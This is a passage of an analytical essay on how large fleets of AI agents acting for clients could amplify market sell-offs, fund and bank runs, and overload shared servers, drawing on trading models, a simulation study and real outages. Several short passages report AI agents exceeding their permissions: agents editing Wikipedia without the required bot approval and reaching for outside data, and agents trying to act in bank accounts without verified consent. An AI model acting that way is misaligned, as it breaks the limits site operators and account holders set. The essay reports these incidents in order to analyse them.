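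In this game, everyone trades faster because trades permanently move the price. In Cardaliaguet and Lehalle's illustrative example, the crowd gets rid of half its net holdings in about a tenth of the available time, compared with about a fifth if trades had no permanent effect on the price.

The traders can get close to equilibrium without conferring or even knowing that they are in a game. Cardaliaguet and Lehalle prove that this happens if each trader observes a rough measure of total trading every day and gradually adjusts its forecast, as long as permanent impact is small enough. Trading agents that learn from their clients' results could end up near the same equilibrium.

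### The race to sell first

Carlin and colleagues compare what sellers do in equilibrium with what would be best for the group. Their traders are indifferent to risk, so only price impact matters. Permanent and temporary impact work as in Almgren and Chriss's model. Their illustration sets the permanent impact coefficient γ at 10 and the temporary impact coefficient η at 1, with one unit to sell over one day.

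A single trader who owns the whole unit does best by selling evenly. The price received is 1 below its starting value in the first moment, because of temporary pressure, and 11 below in the last, so the average loss is 6. A thousand traders with a thousandth of a unit each would also lose 6 on average if they all sold evenly. But any one of them could sell everything at the start and lose only about 1. As more of them think of this, the early price gets worse, until moving a sale earlier no longer pays. In equilibrium, each of n identical traders sells at a speed that falls over time in proportion to

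exp[−((n − 1)/(n + 1)) · (γ/η) · t]

For a single trader, the exponent is zero and the pace of selling is even. The more sellers there are, the faster they sell at the start. The figures below follow from Carlin and colleagues' formulas, with the same total amount sold in every row.

| Sellers | Sold in the first tenth of the day | Average loss per unit | Part due to temporary pressure |
|---|---|---|---|
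| One, or any number selling evenly | 10% | 6.0 | 1.0 |
| 2, racing | 29% | 6.8 | 1.8 |
| 10, racing | 56% | 9.1 | 4.1 |
| 1,000, racing | 63% | 10.0 | 5.0 |

With 1,000 sellers, the price drops by about 10 almost immediately and stays there, so no time to sell is much better than any other and each seller loses about 10. The additional 4 goes to whoever buys from them. An outsider who has to sell early in the day also gets the lower price.

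The sellers race because they know about one another. A trader who believes it is alone sells evenly, since that is the best plan for a lone seller. If 1,000 traders each believed this, they would follow the schedule that is best for the group without intending to, though each would badly underestimate its own losses, like the agent that expected 2 basis points. If they all learned about the others, their forecasts would improve, but each trader's loss would rise by two thirds. Giving each agent a better forecast of the crowd can therefore leave all of their clients worse off.

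How much the losses grow depends on the ratio of permanent to temporary impact. If γ is 1 instead of 10, a race among very many sellers raises their losses by only about 5%, because selling early gains them little. The comparison also assumes that uninformed agents would have sold slowly. In practice, an agent with $20,000 to sell and an estimated impact of 2 basis points may well sell everything at once. A forecast of the crowd then can't make it sell any faster, and could lead it to wait for the price to recover. Better forecasts do the most damage where something such as a broker's standard timetable had been slowing the agents down.

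Traders who don't need to sell may join in too. *Predatory Trading* (Brunnermeier and Pedersen, 2005) gives an example with two traders who hold eight shares each at a price of 116. Each share sold lowers the price by 1. One trader is in trouble and has to sell everything. If the other did nothing, the price would fall to 108 and the troubled trader would get an average of 112 per share. Instead, the other trader sells eight shares at the same time, and the price falls to 100. The troubled trader now gets an average of 108 per share, or 32 less in total. The other trader then buys eight shares back as the price climbs from 100 to 108, paying an average of 104, and makes a profit of 32.

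The price falls by 2 instead of 1 for each share the troubled trader sells. Brunnermeier and Pedersen conclude that a trader who estimates price impact in normal times will underestimate the cost of having to sell in a crisis. They also find that traders start selling immediately if they foresee being forced to sell later.

More predators make the outcome less severe in this model because they compete to buy the shares back and start sooner, whereas more forced sellers make it worse in Carlin and colleagues' model because none of them is waiting to buy. The saver's fleet looks more like a crowd of forced sellers, since its clients have all asked to sell. A fleet of agents that trade for profit might behave more like the predators.

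Professional traders sometimes avoid these races. Carlin and colleagues quote a *New York Times* report that Citigroup sold €11 billion of European government bonds within minutes in August 2004, then bought some back at lower prices less than an hour later. Rivals complained that the bank had broken an unspoken agreement not to flood the market. Carlin and colleagues explain such agreements as a repeated game, in which a dealer holds back today because it may be in trouble tomorrow and the others could retaliate. Cooperation fails when unusually large sums are at stake, or when one dealer is much more likely than another to get into trouble. In one of their examples with two dealers, cooperation fails if either has more than 64% of the business.

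Thousands of agents on an anonymous exchange can't retaliate, because they can't tell which of them sold first. Restraint would have to come from a decision rule the copies share, or from a limit somebody places on the whole fleet.

### What the models leave out

The racing models assume linear impact, mostly because that makes them solvable, while the evidence on large orders favors square-root impact. The difference may matter less than it seems. *The Subtle Interplay between Square-root Impact, Order Imbalance & Volatility* tries to reconcile the square-root law with a roughly linear relation between price changes and the total imbalance of orders, and Bucci and colleagues also found a linear relation when the imbalance was small. If square-root impact holds in a race, the reward for being among the very first to sell is larger than in Carlin and colleagues' model, because the price falls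 fastest at the start.

In the racing models, each trade's effect on the price is also either permanent or gone immediately, although real impact fades gradually. *Optimal Execution among N Traders with Transient Price Impact* (2025) and *Trading with the Crowd* (2021) derive equilibria in which impact fades. In *Trading with the Crowd*, each agent adjusts its price forecast for the distortion that everyone else's orders have already caused.

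A fleet that sells everything within a minute also differs from the orders used to establish the square-root law. Bucci and colleagues excluded metaorders that lasted two minutes or less and those that made up 30% or more of trading while they lasted. *Order Splitting and Liquidity Replenishment Are Jointly Necessary for the Square-Root Law* (2026) removed features from a simulated market and found that the law depends on traders splitting their orders and on new offers replacing the ones those orders use up. When 1,000 agents sell in the same second, there is hardly time for either. The estimate of 63 basis points could therefore be much too low for a sudden burst of selling, and none of these studies shows by how much.

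Most of these models also keep γ, η and volatility fixed during the selling. In a real panic, buyers withdraw and falling prices set off more sales. Kohli's simulation includes some of this feedback, since the agents' trades increase recent volatility, which raises the price impact of later trades.

Carlin and colleagues assume that traders know how much the others have to sell. That is realistic for a corporate bond that a few dealers trade by phone, but an agent on a stock exchange normally doesn't know this about strangers. If it knows that many copies of its model have similar instructions, however, its own decision to sell is good evidence that they are selling too, even before their orders affect the price. A purely self-interested agent would use that evidence to sell sooner.

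## How automated selling and withdrawals feed on themselves

In the examples so far, each client had a fixed amount to sell. Many automated risk rules instead trigger sales when the price falls, and more sales if it falls further. If such rules control enough money, one round of selling can lower the price enough to set off the next.

### The loop and its gain

Suppose an agent manages $100 in savings for a client who wants to keep at least $80. One common rule is to hold three times the $20 difference, or $60, in shares and the rest in cash. If shares fall by 10%, the client loses $6 and has $94 left, which is $14 above the minimum. The rule now allows only $42 in shares, so the agent sells $12 of the remaining $54. This is a reasonable way to protect one client, but if thousands of agents do it, their sales push the price down again, and then they all have to sell more.

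The *loop gain*, written κ, is the fraction of a price move that automated reactions to it produce again in the next round. If bad news lowers the price by Δp, the first reaction lowers it by another κΔp, the reaction to that by κ²Δp, and so on. Call the total T. Everything after the first move is a reaction to an earlier move, so the reactions add up to κT. Therefore T = Δp + κT, which gives

Total move = Δp/(1 − κ)

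When κ is 0.5, the total fall is twice the first move, so a 2% fall becomes 4%. When κ is 0.8, the total is five times the first move, so 2% becomes 10%. If κ is 1 or more, each round is at least as large as the one before, and the fall continues until something stops it, such as new buyers, a trading halt or the sellers running out of shares.

Kohli's *Decorrelating the Advice Layer*, the simulation of savings agents mentioned earlier, calculates κ by multiplying four things: the agents' share of the market, the fraction of their money that follows the rule, the amount the rule sells for each 1% fall, and the price impact of each dollar sold. Of these, an agent normally knows only how much its own rule will sell. If twice as many people start using the rule, κ can rise from 0.4 to 0.8 without any change in the rule. The total move then grows from 1.7 to five times the first move, so a rule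 that caused no trouble in a small fleet may become dangerous as the fleet grows.

### Why most cascades stop

The formula assumes that every dollar of selling moves the price by the same amount. Under the square-root law, each additional dollar moves it less than the one before, with an effect proportional to 1/√F, where F is the backlog of unabsorbed selling. When the backlog quadruples, the gain κ halves, so a cascade that starts with a κ of 0.8 continues at 0.4. Kohli concludes that cascades therefore tend to limit themselves.

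Rising volatility can offset this slowdown because price impact is proportional to volatility. If volatility doubles while the backlog quadruples, κ is back at 0.8. The square-root law may also fail when thousands of agents sell within a minute, so a cascade that fast might not slow down in the same way.

### October 1987 and August 2007

The rule in the $100 example is a simple form of *portfolio insurance*, which American institutions used widely in the 1980s. By October 1987, according to Kohli, it covered $60–90 billion of shares. Prices fell by about 10% in the middle of that month. The presidential task force that later investigated the crash calculated that the formulas required at least $12 billion of sales by the evening of Friday 16 October, but that the insurers had sold less than $4 billion. Anyone who understood the formulas could tell that more selling was coming and had a reason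 to sell first. On Monday the Dow Jones Industrial Average fell by 22.6%.

It's hard to say how much of the crash came from the loop. For κ to be 0.5, the $12 billion of sales that followed a 10% fall would have had to push the market down by another 5%. That isn't absurd, but share prices also crashed in countries with very little portfolio insurance, so the formulas can't fully explain the crash.

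In August 2007, losses hit quantitative equity funds, which use statistical models to buy shares they expect to do well and bet against shares they expect to do badly. Many of these funds held similar positions. When some cut their positions, they sold shares the others owned and bought shares the others had bet against. The others lost money on both and had to cut their positions too. The economists Khandani and Lo reconstructed the episode by simulating a simple strategy of this kind, which lost nearly 7% in three days, then regained almost 6% on the fourth. Funds that had borrowed heavily lost several times as much, and funds that had already cut their positions missed the recovery.

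The S&P 500 ended that week slightly higher. The funds were selling some shares and buying others, so their trades roughly canceled out across the market. The portfolio insurers of 1987, by contrast, were all selling. Agents could cause either kind of trouble, depending on whether they have similar opinions about individual shares or similar rules for leaving the market.

### A simulated fleet of savings agents

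Kohli's October 2026 simulation includes both. Each agent manages one client's money in a market of 20 large American companies. To produce realistic prices, Kohli reshuffled 8,312 days of historical returns from 1990 to 2022 in blocks averaging 20 days, which keeps turbulent days clustered. The agents' trades then move those prices according to the square-root law.

Each agent's opinion of a share combines a part common to all models, a part specific to the client's model provider, and a part specific to the client. Kohli set the common part using the correlations that Ross and colleagues measured, and assigned 80.5% of clients to the largest provider, matching its share of worldwide chatbot use in September 2026. Clients talk to their agents more often after large price moves, and the agent updates the client's portfolio each time they talk.

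A separate risk check runs every day. Half of the agents have a volatility target, which reduces the client's shareholdings when recent price swings exceed a limit. Three in ten have a drawdown control, which halves the shareholdings when the client's savings have fallen more than 15% from their peak. The agents trade as soon as either rule applies.

Kohli measures how far the agents' own trading pushes the market down over five days. In the worst 1% of cases, the fall exceeded 62 basis points when agents managed 1% of the market, 141 at 5% and 216 at 15%. Fifteen times as much money caused about three and a half times the loss, roughly as the square-root law predicts. The figures are not precise, since another set of runs at 5% gave 195 basis points instead of 141.

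The agents hardly affected ordinary volatility, which was 19.5% a year without them and 19.7% when they managed 15% of the market, so a regulator who watched only volatility would miss the danger. An older type of automated adviser, which reviewed each client once a month on staggered dates, produced smaller tail losses even though it worked from the same opinions. The agents' tail losses were 1.47 to 1.90 times as large, but the uncertainty is wide; at a 5% market share, the ratio was 1.82, give or take 0.79.

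Kohli also replayed real crises with agents added. In the crash of early 2020, the 20 shares fell by 39.7%. Agents managing 10% of the market would have deepened that fall by another 858 basis points, to about 48%. They would have added 253 basis points in 1998 and 178 in 2011, but would not have deepened the slower declines of 2008 and 2022. In 2008 the agents sold early and bought back as volatility eased, before prices reached their lowest point. One problem is that the replays leave other investors' behavior unchanged. If prices had fallen further, bargain hunters might have bought more, or frightened investors might have sold more.

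Little of the damage seems to come from the feedback loop itself. Even when Kohli gave every agent a risk rule, made price impact linear and raised the agents' share to 20%, the estimated κ reached only 0.06, which would make the total move about 6% larger than the initial one. Kohli's fragility index, a proposed warning measure for regulators, also predicted losses just as well without κ as with it. The κ estimate compares each day's agent trades with the previous day's prices, so it may miss slower feedback through volatility. If the estimate is right, most of the harm comes from many agents reacting at once to the same outside shock, and interrupting later rounds of selling would help less than spreading out the first reaction.

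### Risk rules matter more than the shared model

The tail loss barely changed when Kohli varied how many model providers the clients used, and if anything it was smaller when they all used one. This is compatible with the variance floor, which makes a fleet on a few related models equivalent to about two independent agents. An agent that prefers one company to another sells the second to buy the first, so a million agents with the same preference can badly distort both prices while taking very little money out of the market as a whole. The risk rules do take money out, because they move part of the client's savings from shares into cash, and many of them do so on the same day.

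Shared opinions still distort the prices of individual stocks, much as they did in August 2007. When Kohli made the agents act more boldly on their opinions, the largest distortions in single stocks rose from 390 to 485 basis points, while the market-wide tail loss barely changed, from 195 to 186.

The shared model also matters when it is wrong about the whole market. Kohli fed the agents five days of false pessimism through one provider at a time. The market fell by 105 basis points when the provider had 80% of the clients, 67 when it had 40%, and 19 when it had 10%. When the false pessimism reached every provider, the market fell by over 120 basis points however the clients were divided.

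This test suggests a qualification to the main finding. In normal conditions, the simulated models differ mostly in which shares they hold, and a fixed rule decides whether to leave the market. A real language model can make that decision too. In the falling-fund example, the saver's agent is instructed to move to safety if the fund runs into trouble, and its model decides what counts as trouble. If copies of the model judge trouble the same way, the shared model becomes a shared risk rule, and spreading clients over more providers might help more than it does in the simulation.

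### What reduced the losses

Kohli tested each remedy below with agents managing 5% of the market, comparing results with and without the remedy for the same prices and clients. The circuit breaker in the table limits the agents' combined trading to 10% of a day's volume once that trading has passed 20%.

| Remedy | Change in tail loss |
|---|---|
| Spreading clients equally over ten model providers | +0.2% |
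| Adding a large random error to each agent's opinions | +12% |
| Spreading each trade over five days | −24% |
| Participation breaker | −35% |
| Varying the settings of the risk rules from client to client | −52% |
| The last three together | −63% |

The combined remedy reduced the tail loss by 59% to 70% across all 14 variations that Kohli tried, such as linear impact or slower recovery of prices. It had no measurable cost to clients. The breaker restricted trading on 14.6% of days when used alone, but on only 0.7% with the other two remedies in place. In the replay of 2020, the combination cut the extra fall from 858 to 252 basis points, although the uncertainty around the second figure is larger than the figure itself.

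Random errors made things worse because they caused the agents to trade constantly. Clients' portfolios turned over more than 11 times a year instead of about once, which cost them 2.26% a year. Varying the risk rules also makes agents differ, but without causing extra trading. One client's agent might sell when volatility reaches 18% and another's when it reaches 22%, and both clients are still protected.

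The best remedy depends on the rule the agents follow. When every agent had a volatility target, varying the settings reduced the tail loss by 65%. Slower trading reduced it by only 19%, because those agents react mainly to turbulence they didn't cause. When every agent had a drawdown control, slower trading reduced the loss by 34%. Varying the settings made no clear difference, since clients with different mixes of shares and cash already reach a 15% loss at different times.

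An operator could make two of these changes alone. It knows its clients' risk rules, so it can vary their settings and spread out their trades. Clients may gain from slower trading because they get better prices. In the simulation, trading over five days left them better off by the equivalent of about 0.4% a year, but every agent had slowed down. Kohli did not test whether one operator's clients would gain if the others kept trading immediately. The breaker needs the total for all operators, which no single operator has.

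These results come from one independent researcher, Kohli, who used Claude, Anthropic's AI model, to help develop the simulation and draft the paper. The simulated agents follow fixed rules and are not language models. All other investors appear only as a formula for price impact, so nobody in the simulation buys cheap shares from the agents or tries to sell before them. Kohli also assumed the agents' share of the market, and even 1% of American shares would be worth more than a thousand times the $250 million in Robinhood's agentic accounts. The ranking of the remedies is probably more reliable than the percentages, since it follows from simple causes, but someone should repeat the test with language models deciding whether to sell.

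### Runs on funds

Investors can also leave a fund by redeeming their shares for cash from the fund itself. The fund may have to sell assets at a poor price to pay them, and the investors who stay bear much of the loss. Each redemption gives the others more reason to redeem. Under the square-root law, each further sale in a market does less damage than the last, but nothing similar slows a run on a fund, and the pressure to leave can grow until the fund has no assets left to sell.

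In *Ex Machina*, a European Central Bank working paper, Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues had AI investors play a game of this kind. Each investor chooses whether to redeem early or stay until the fund's investment matures. Everyone should redeem if the investment is weak enough and stay if it is strong enough. In between, theory allows either outcome, because each investor does best by doing what the others do.

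The researchers compared two kinds of AI. *Q-learning* algorithms learn by trial and error, adjusting a score for each action based on the payoffs they receive. Language models reason about a written description of the game. Both made the right choice when the investment was clearly weak or clearly strong. In the middle range, the Q-learning investors all learned to switch from redeeming to staying at the same cutoff, while some language models redeemed and others stayed.

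The researchers then added a risk that the investment would fail and pay nothing, while keeping the average payoff the same. The language models behaved much as before. The Q-learning investors all redeemed, even when the investment was strong and staying would have paid more. *Financial stability in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026), a summary by the same researchers, attributes this to the "hot stove effect", named after a cat that burns itself once and then avoids cold stoves too. An algorithm that stays and loses everything lowers its score for staying. After a few such losses it mostly redeems, so it rarely gets the experience that would correct the score.

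The language models split because they had different beliefs about what the others would do. They were identical and had the same instructions, but the instructions favored neither belief. When the researchers gave each model a slightly different private estimate of the investment's strength, the models' beliefs became more alike and they acted together, close to the cutoff that theory predicts. Differences in information usually make agents less alike, as in Hansen and Lee's trading experiment, but here the private estimates gave the models a basis for choosing.

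Anand and colleagues describe the language models as less prone to runs but harder to predict. The unpredictability may matter less in a very large fleet. If each copy independently has a 30% chance of redeeming, close to 30% of a million copies will redeem every time. But a new model or a reworded prompt could change the 30% to 70% without anyone noticing beforehand. The investors in the game also could not see one another redeem, whereas real agents may see a fund shrinking. Hashemi and colleagues found that language models can strongly follow a crowd when they see what others have chosen.

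An agent gives up less by holding back in the redemption game than in the race to sell first, where it gains by selling early even if everyone else is patient. In the middle range of the redemption game, an agent does best for its client by staying if its fellow investors all stay. A developer could therefore train every copy to stay unless the fund is clearly weak. If the copies hold enough of the fund and expect one another to follow this rule, none would do better for its client by breaking it. The rule would not save a fund that is really failing, and an agent that stayed in one because of the rule would lose its client money.

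### Deposits that move by themselves

Banks face the same problem as funds, since they lend out most of the money that depositors can withdraw. Michael Barr, a governor of the US Federal Reserve, discussed AI agents' effect on deposits in a speech on 16 November 2026, *Some potential financial stability implications of artificial intelligence*. He said that agents could instantly detect a better interest rate or a sign of trouble at a bank and move customers' money by themselves, "potentially accelerating runs that unfold in minutes" (Charles, 2026, *Fed Governor Warns That AI Can Access Your Bank Account Without Permission*). Banks and regulators would not have time to respond.

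Agents that search for the best interest rate every day could drain a healthy bank of deposits without any panic. A depositor whose money is insured has little reason to fear a bank failure, but may still want another half a percent of interest. Many people leave money in a low-paying account because moving it is a nuisance, and banks rely on this when they make long-term loans. If agents moved the money and the bank then had to sell bonds at a loss to pay the depositors, it would become less healthy, and agents that watch for signs of trouble would have a reason to leave too.

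Barr also said that major banks had found agents trying to act in customers' accounts without consent the banks could verify. Barr's proposed safeguards include strict authentication, consent for specific actions, and technical limits on what agents can do. Authentication and consent would stop impostors, but not a run by genuine agents doing what their clients asked. A daily limit on how much an agent can transfer might stop such a run.

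This warning is about the future, since Barr acknowledged that generative AI was not yet widely used for autonomous trading, according to EconoTimes' *Fed Warns AI Agents Could Speed Bank Runs* (2026). Reuters' *Fed's Barr warns on AI risks to financial system* (2026) reports that 87% of the contacts in a recent Federal Reserve survey named AI as a risk to the financial system, but it doesn't include runs among the worries it lists, which are cyberattacks, complex financing of AI companies, and a fall in share prices if AI earnings slow.

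Crosman (2026), in *AI agent bank runs possible but unlikely, experts say*, cites technical hurdles and depositors' inertia as reasons to doubt that agents will cause bank runs any time soon. Both are plausible for now, but inertia protects a bank only while customers have to move their money themselves. Once a customer has told an agent to keep the money wherever it earns the most, the agent will move it whenever another bank pays more, unless the customer intervenes.

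## How agents crowd roads, networks and online services

Agents get their clients a worse price when too many of them sell at once. When too many use the same road or website, everybody waits, including people without an agent, and some people never get through.

### Two roads

The economist Arthur Pigou described the problem in 1920 with a choice between two roads. In the usual modern version, one road is long but wide and always takes an hour. The other is short but narrow, and takes x hours when a share x of the drivers use it. If 1,000 drivers each pick the faster road, they all end up on the short one, since it never takes longer than the other. It then takes the full hour, so the average cost is 1. If half of them took the long road, the rest would need only half an hour, and the average would be

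½ × ½ + ½ × 1 = ¾

No other split does better.

To find what one more driver costs the others, let c(x) be the time each user needs when the load is x. All users together spend x·c(x). A little extra load raises that total by its derivative:

c(x) + x·c′(x)

The first term is the newcomer's own time. The second, x·c′(x), is the external cost, which is the delay the newcomer causes each user multiplied by the number of users. When all 1,000 drivers are on the short road, each adds 3.6 seconds to everyone else's trip. That delay totals about an hour, and none of it is included in the driver's own travel time.

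The first driver to switch to the long road therefore saves the others a combined total of almost an hour and loses nothing. Later drivers lose more time and save the others less. Once 500 have switched, the next would lose half an hour to save the others a total of half an hour, so further switching would not reduce total travel time.

Now suppose one operator's agents choose routes for 100 of the 1,000 drivers. If the operator cares only about its own clients, it should send 50 of them the long way. The short road then takes 57 minutes, so its clients average 58.5 minutes and the other 900 drivers take 57. Both groups gain on average, but the clients have to take turns on the long road to share their gain fairly. If the operator sends all 100 the long way, the other drivers take only 54 minutes, but its own clients take an hour again. As in the falling-fund example, some restraint benefits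 the operator's own clients, and any further restraint benefits only others.

The waste is larger when a road stays fast until it is nearly full and then jams, which is closer to how computer servers behave. If the short road took x¹⁰ hours, where x is the share of drivers on it, selfish drivers would still all use it and spend an hour each. With 79% of them on the short road and the rest on the long one, the average would be only 17 minutes.

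### Why a busy server slows down suddenly

Suppose a server can handle μ requests a second and receives λ. In the standard textbook model, where both the arrivals and the work each request needs vary randomly, the average time from request to answer is

Delay = 1/(μ − λ)

Applying the external-cost formula to this gives λ/(μ − λ)², the total delay that one more request causes for everyone else. The table uses a capacity of 100 requests a second.

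| Requests per second | Average delay | Total delay one more request causes others |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 20 milliseconds | 20 milliseconds |
| 80 | 50 milliseconds | 200 milliseconds |
| 95 | 200 milliseconds | 3.8 seconds |
| 99 | 1 second | 99 seconds |

At a load of 100 or more, the queue grows without limit. An agent that measures only its own delay misses most of the delay it causes. At a load of 99, it waits one second, which gives it little reason to stop, but it adds 99 times as much delay for other users.

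The timing of agents' requests matters as much as their number. Suppose a server can handle 100 requests a second. If 200,000 agents each send one request at random moments over an hour, the server gets about 56 a second and answers almost at once. If they all send their requests within the same minute, the server needs about 33 minutes to answer them. A person without an agent who visits at the end of that minute joins a queue of about 194,000 requests, and in practice probably sees an error message.

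The load also depends on how many requests an agent makes for each task. A person booking a hotel might look at five hotels, while an agent could easily check fifty. Robinhood's figure of about 200 tool uses per account per day gives a rough idea of the scale, though it isn't a count per task.

### How retries keep a server down

Most programs resend a request if they get no answer. This is sensible for one program, but when thousands do it, a short interruption can become a long one.

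Suppose the same server gets 80 new requests a second, and each client gives up after one second and tries again, up to three times. The server then stalls for five seconds. At least 400 requests pile up, so the next one has to wait four seconds or more. If clients kept waiting, the server would clear that backlog in about 20 seconds. But they give up after one second, so each request turns into four and the server receives 320 a second. If it can't recognise abandoned requests, it answers them anyway, and the backlog keeps growing even though the original fault is over. New demand would have to fall below 25 requests a second before the server could recover.

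If clients never stop retrying and a fraction p of all attempts fail, the total load is λ/(1 − p). This is the loop-gain formula from falling markets, with p in place of κ. When half of the attempts fail, 80 new requests produce 160 attempts. A cascade of selling tends to weaken, but more load on a server makes more attempts fail, so the gain rises with the load.

Agents could add another layer of retries. If an agent calls a tool four times before giving up, and the software beneath it makes four attempts per call, one failed task produces 16 attempts. Engineers usually limit the load from retries by making clients wait for a random time after each failure, with longer waits as failures continue.

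### The Wisconsin time server

On the morning of 14 May 2003, a flood of traffic hit a public server at the University of Wisconsin–Madison that provided the time to other computers. Staff assumed it was an attack and blocked it within three hours. The campus network normally received at most about 40,000 packets a second, but a month later the blocked traffic alone had passed 250,000 and was still growing, according to the university's *Flawed Routers Flood University of Wisconsin Internet Time Server* (2003).

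The packets came from home routers made by Netgear, which had written the server's address into the software of 707,147 devices. After getting a reply, a router waited between a minute and a day, depending on the model, before sending another request, but if it got no reply, it tried again every second. One 76-byte request a second is a trivial load, but if none of the routers got a reply, the server would receive over 700,000 requests a second. If they all got replies and sent requests every ten minutes, it would receive about 1,200 a second.

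Blocking the routers' requests, a normal response to an attack, made the flood worse. Plonka and Boschi (2016) report in *The Internet of Things Old and Unmanaged* that it subsided when the university began answering the routers again. An ordinary network failure could also start a flood. Light Blue Touchpaper's *When firmware attacks! (DDoS by D-Link)* explains that after an outage, the routers' requests caused so much congestion that answers got lost, which kept the congestion going for hours.

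Netgear's retry rule was a design flaw, but many copies of a program can overload a server without such a flaw. In 2002 a clock-setting program called Tardis overwhelmed a web server at Trinity College Dublin with about 420 requests a second, according to *The Rising Tide*. Some users had set the program to ask once a minute, and about 25,000 users at that setting would have been enough to produce that load.

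Netgear released corrected software in July 2003, but few owners knew that their router requested the time, and neither the company nor the university expected them to install the update. About 3,560 of the devices were still sending requests in 2016. A downloadable AI model running on customers' machines would be just as hard to correct, unlike one that runs on the developer's own computers.

### GitHub's growth and its outages

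Coding agents are the clearest recent example of delegated agents adding load to a shared service through permitted work. Many of them use GitHub, a site where programmers store code and review one another's changes. In October 2025 GitHub began a plan to increase its capacity tenfold, and by February 2026 it had decided to design for thirty times its current scale. Vlad Fedorov, its chief technology officer, said the main driver was the rapid growth of agentic software development since December 2025. A single proposed change can involve file storage, automated tests, search, notifications and several databases. A delay in one can affect the others, and Fedorov noted that "retries amplify traffic".

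Some of these figures come second-hand from *GitHub，被AI 打穿了*, a Chinese technology article (宇航猿, 2026). Programmers and agents were saving 275 million sets of changes ("commits") a week on GitHub in 2026, about 14 times the pace of 2025, when the year's total was about a billion. Agents opened about 17 million proposed changes in March 2026, up from 4 million the previous September. Claude Code alone made 2.6 million commits a week, or 4.5% of those in public projects. That is far too few to explain the whole increase, but other agents contribute too, and such counts can miss agents that work under their users' names.

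There is therefore good evidence that load has grown, but this growth did not directly cause most of the outages that GitHub has explained. On 9 February much of the site failed because engineers had cut the refresh time of a store of user settings from 12 hours to two. Work normally spread over 12 hours arrived in two and overloaded a database that handled logins. On 23 April a software fault unrelated to load merged code incorrectly in 658 projects. On 27 April a search system did become overloaded, but GitHub suspected that the cause was a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

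宇航猿 reports that Fedorov nevertheless traced the failures to shared weaknesses: fast-growing load, services so closely linked that local faults spread, and poor protection against misbehaving clients. The queueing formula makes this plausible, because a mistake that adds ten requests a second hardly matters at a load of 50 but is disastrous at 95. But GitHub has an interest in blaming growth instead of its own engineering, and incidents did not rise steadily with traffic. GitHub (2026) counted six in February, four in March, ten in April and nine in May, and the company had eight in July.

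### Wikimedia's outage in May

On 5 October 2026 the Wikimedia Foundation, the charity that runs Wikipedia, said that agents operated by OpenAI had sent its sites millions of automated requests, crawling millions of pages and making hundreds of thousands of data queries. It said this traffic may have contributed to a partial outage in May. Greig (2026), in *Wikimedia Foundation*, reports that the agents also edited pages without the approval that Wikipedia requires of bots, and tried to use a note-taking tool to fetch data from other websites. The incident shows how an overload spreads, but it is weak evidence of how well-behaved delegated agents would act, because these agents were not doing permitted work for a client.

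Wikimedia Phabricator's *Investigate rdf-streaming-updater consumer failures in eqiad* (2026) describes an outage of the Wikidata Query Service, which runs searches on Wikidata, the database of facts behind Wikipedia. On 7 May, scrapers (programs that copy data in bulk) began to overload the service. Its limit on requests also applied to the program that kept its data current, so the data went out of date. This triggered a safeguard that slows requests to Wikidata itself, so the overload also affected people who had never used the query service.

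The disruption lasted almost four days, according to Novaknown's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Ran up a Bill* (2026). At the peak, half of all outside queries timed out, and six servers were answering with data more than 20 hours old. Engineers based their first limits on a sample of one request in 128, which missed one of the scrapers. They found it on the fourth day by studying fuller records, and timeouts returned to normal once they limited its requests. The limits also restricted legitimate users.

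In their account, the engineers blame scrapers but do not name OpenAI, and Wikimedia has not said that the missed scraper belonged to OpenAI. The service was already fragile because it depended on database software that its makers abandoned in 2018. OpenAI's agents may have made the outage worse, but nobody has shown that it would have been avoided without them.

An overload doesn't always have an obvious source. Wikimedia Phabricator's *WDQS high load/lag incident 2025-11-10* (2025) records that staff at first found no blatantly abusive traffic during an earlier overload. The combined traffic of many modest users may have been too much, or the usual tools may have missed a heavy user, as they did in May.

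Automated requests also tend to take more resources to serve than human ones. People mostly read popular pages, and the Wikimedia Foundation keeps copies of those in data centres near its readers. Crawlers visit obscure pages too, so more of their requests reach the main data centres. According to figures quoted by The Signpost (2025), bots made about 35% of page views but at least 65% of the most resource-intensive traffic. A delegated agent that looks up obscure facts for a client would probably use more resources than the average reader for the same reason.

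Small sites have less capacity to absorb this traffic. Requests to museum-digital, a platform for museum collections, rose from 10–30 a second to 500–700 a second in about a year (museum-digital, 2025). The platform partly blamed aggressive scraping for its least stable week in about four years. Again, these were scrapers, not agents carrying out tasks for users.

### Who does the waiting

When a seller hurries, a buyer gains part of what the seller loses, but nobody gains the time that people lose in a queue. When many sellers act at once, each also bears part of the cost through a lower price, whereas an agent using a free website pays nothing for its requests, and waiting may not deter it. Delay may therefore drive away people, who give up after a few seconds, but not agents, which can do other work and come back.

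Wikidata's safeguard can also penalise restraint, because it slows only bots that respect its signal and lets others carry on. When the delay stayed high for days in spring 2026, requests from bots that respected the signal kept failing, as a user reported in Wikimedia Phabricator's *Pywikibot reports maxlag retry error*.

Websites could respond by blocking all agents, but that would shut out people who have good reasons to use one. Pattison, Boulos and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* that anyone entitled to use a service should normally be able to send an agent, and that sites should restrict agents only to prevent concrete harm, by the least restrictive means. Overload is a concrete harm, but this test is hard to apply to one agent at a time because the harm comes from the agents' combined use. A site that offers free access to everyone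 may also have assumed that people would use it at human speed.

In *eBay v. Bidder's Edge* (2000), a US judge stopped a company from crawling eBay's auctions, although its crawler made up only about 1.5% of the site's daily traffic. The judge reasoned in part that allowing this crawler would encourage others, which together might shut out eBay's customers. Even a share that small can cause long delays when a server is nearly full. On a server that can handle 100 requests a second, removing 1.5% of the traffic cuts the average delay from 50 to 47 milliseconds when 80 requests arrive each second, but from 1 second to 0.4 when 99 arrive. In *Intel v. Hamidi* (2003), California's Supreme Court rejected a claim similar to eBay's because the defendant's mass emails had neither damaged nor impaired Intel's computers. A website would find it hard to prove that any one agent among thousands had caused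 such harm.

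## What an agent owes its principal and what it owes others

When many agents act at once, each can often reduce the burden on other people by waiting, taking a slower route or asking for less. But this restraint may leave its principal worse off, and the principal has usually not asked for it. The arguments for and against such restraint come mainly from moral philosophy and the law of agency, which governs people who act for others.

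### The case against restraint

The *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), the American Law Institute's summary of American agency law, states that an agent must act loyally for the principal's benefit in everything connected with their relationship. Courts often follow it. FINRA, which regulates American brokers, also requires them to use reasonable diligence to get the customer a price as favorable as market conditions allow, a duty called *best execution*. Neither duty requires a broker to consider a pension fund that has to sell later in the day.

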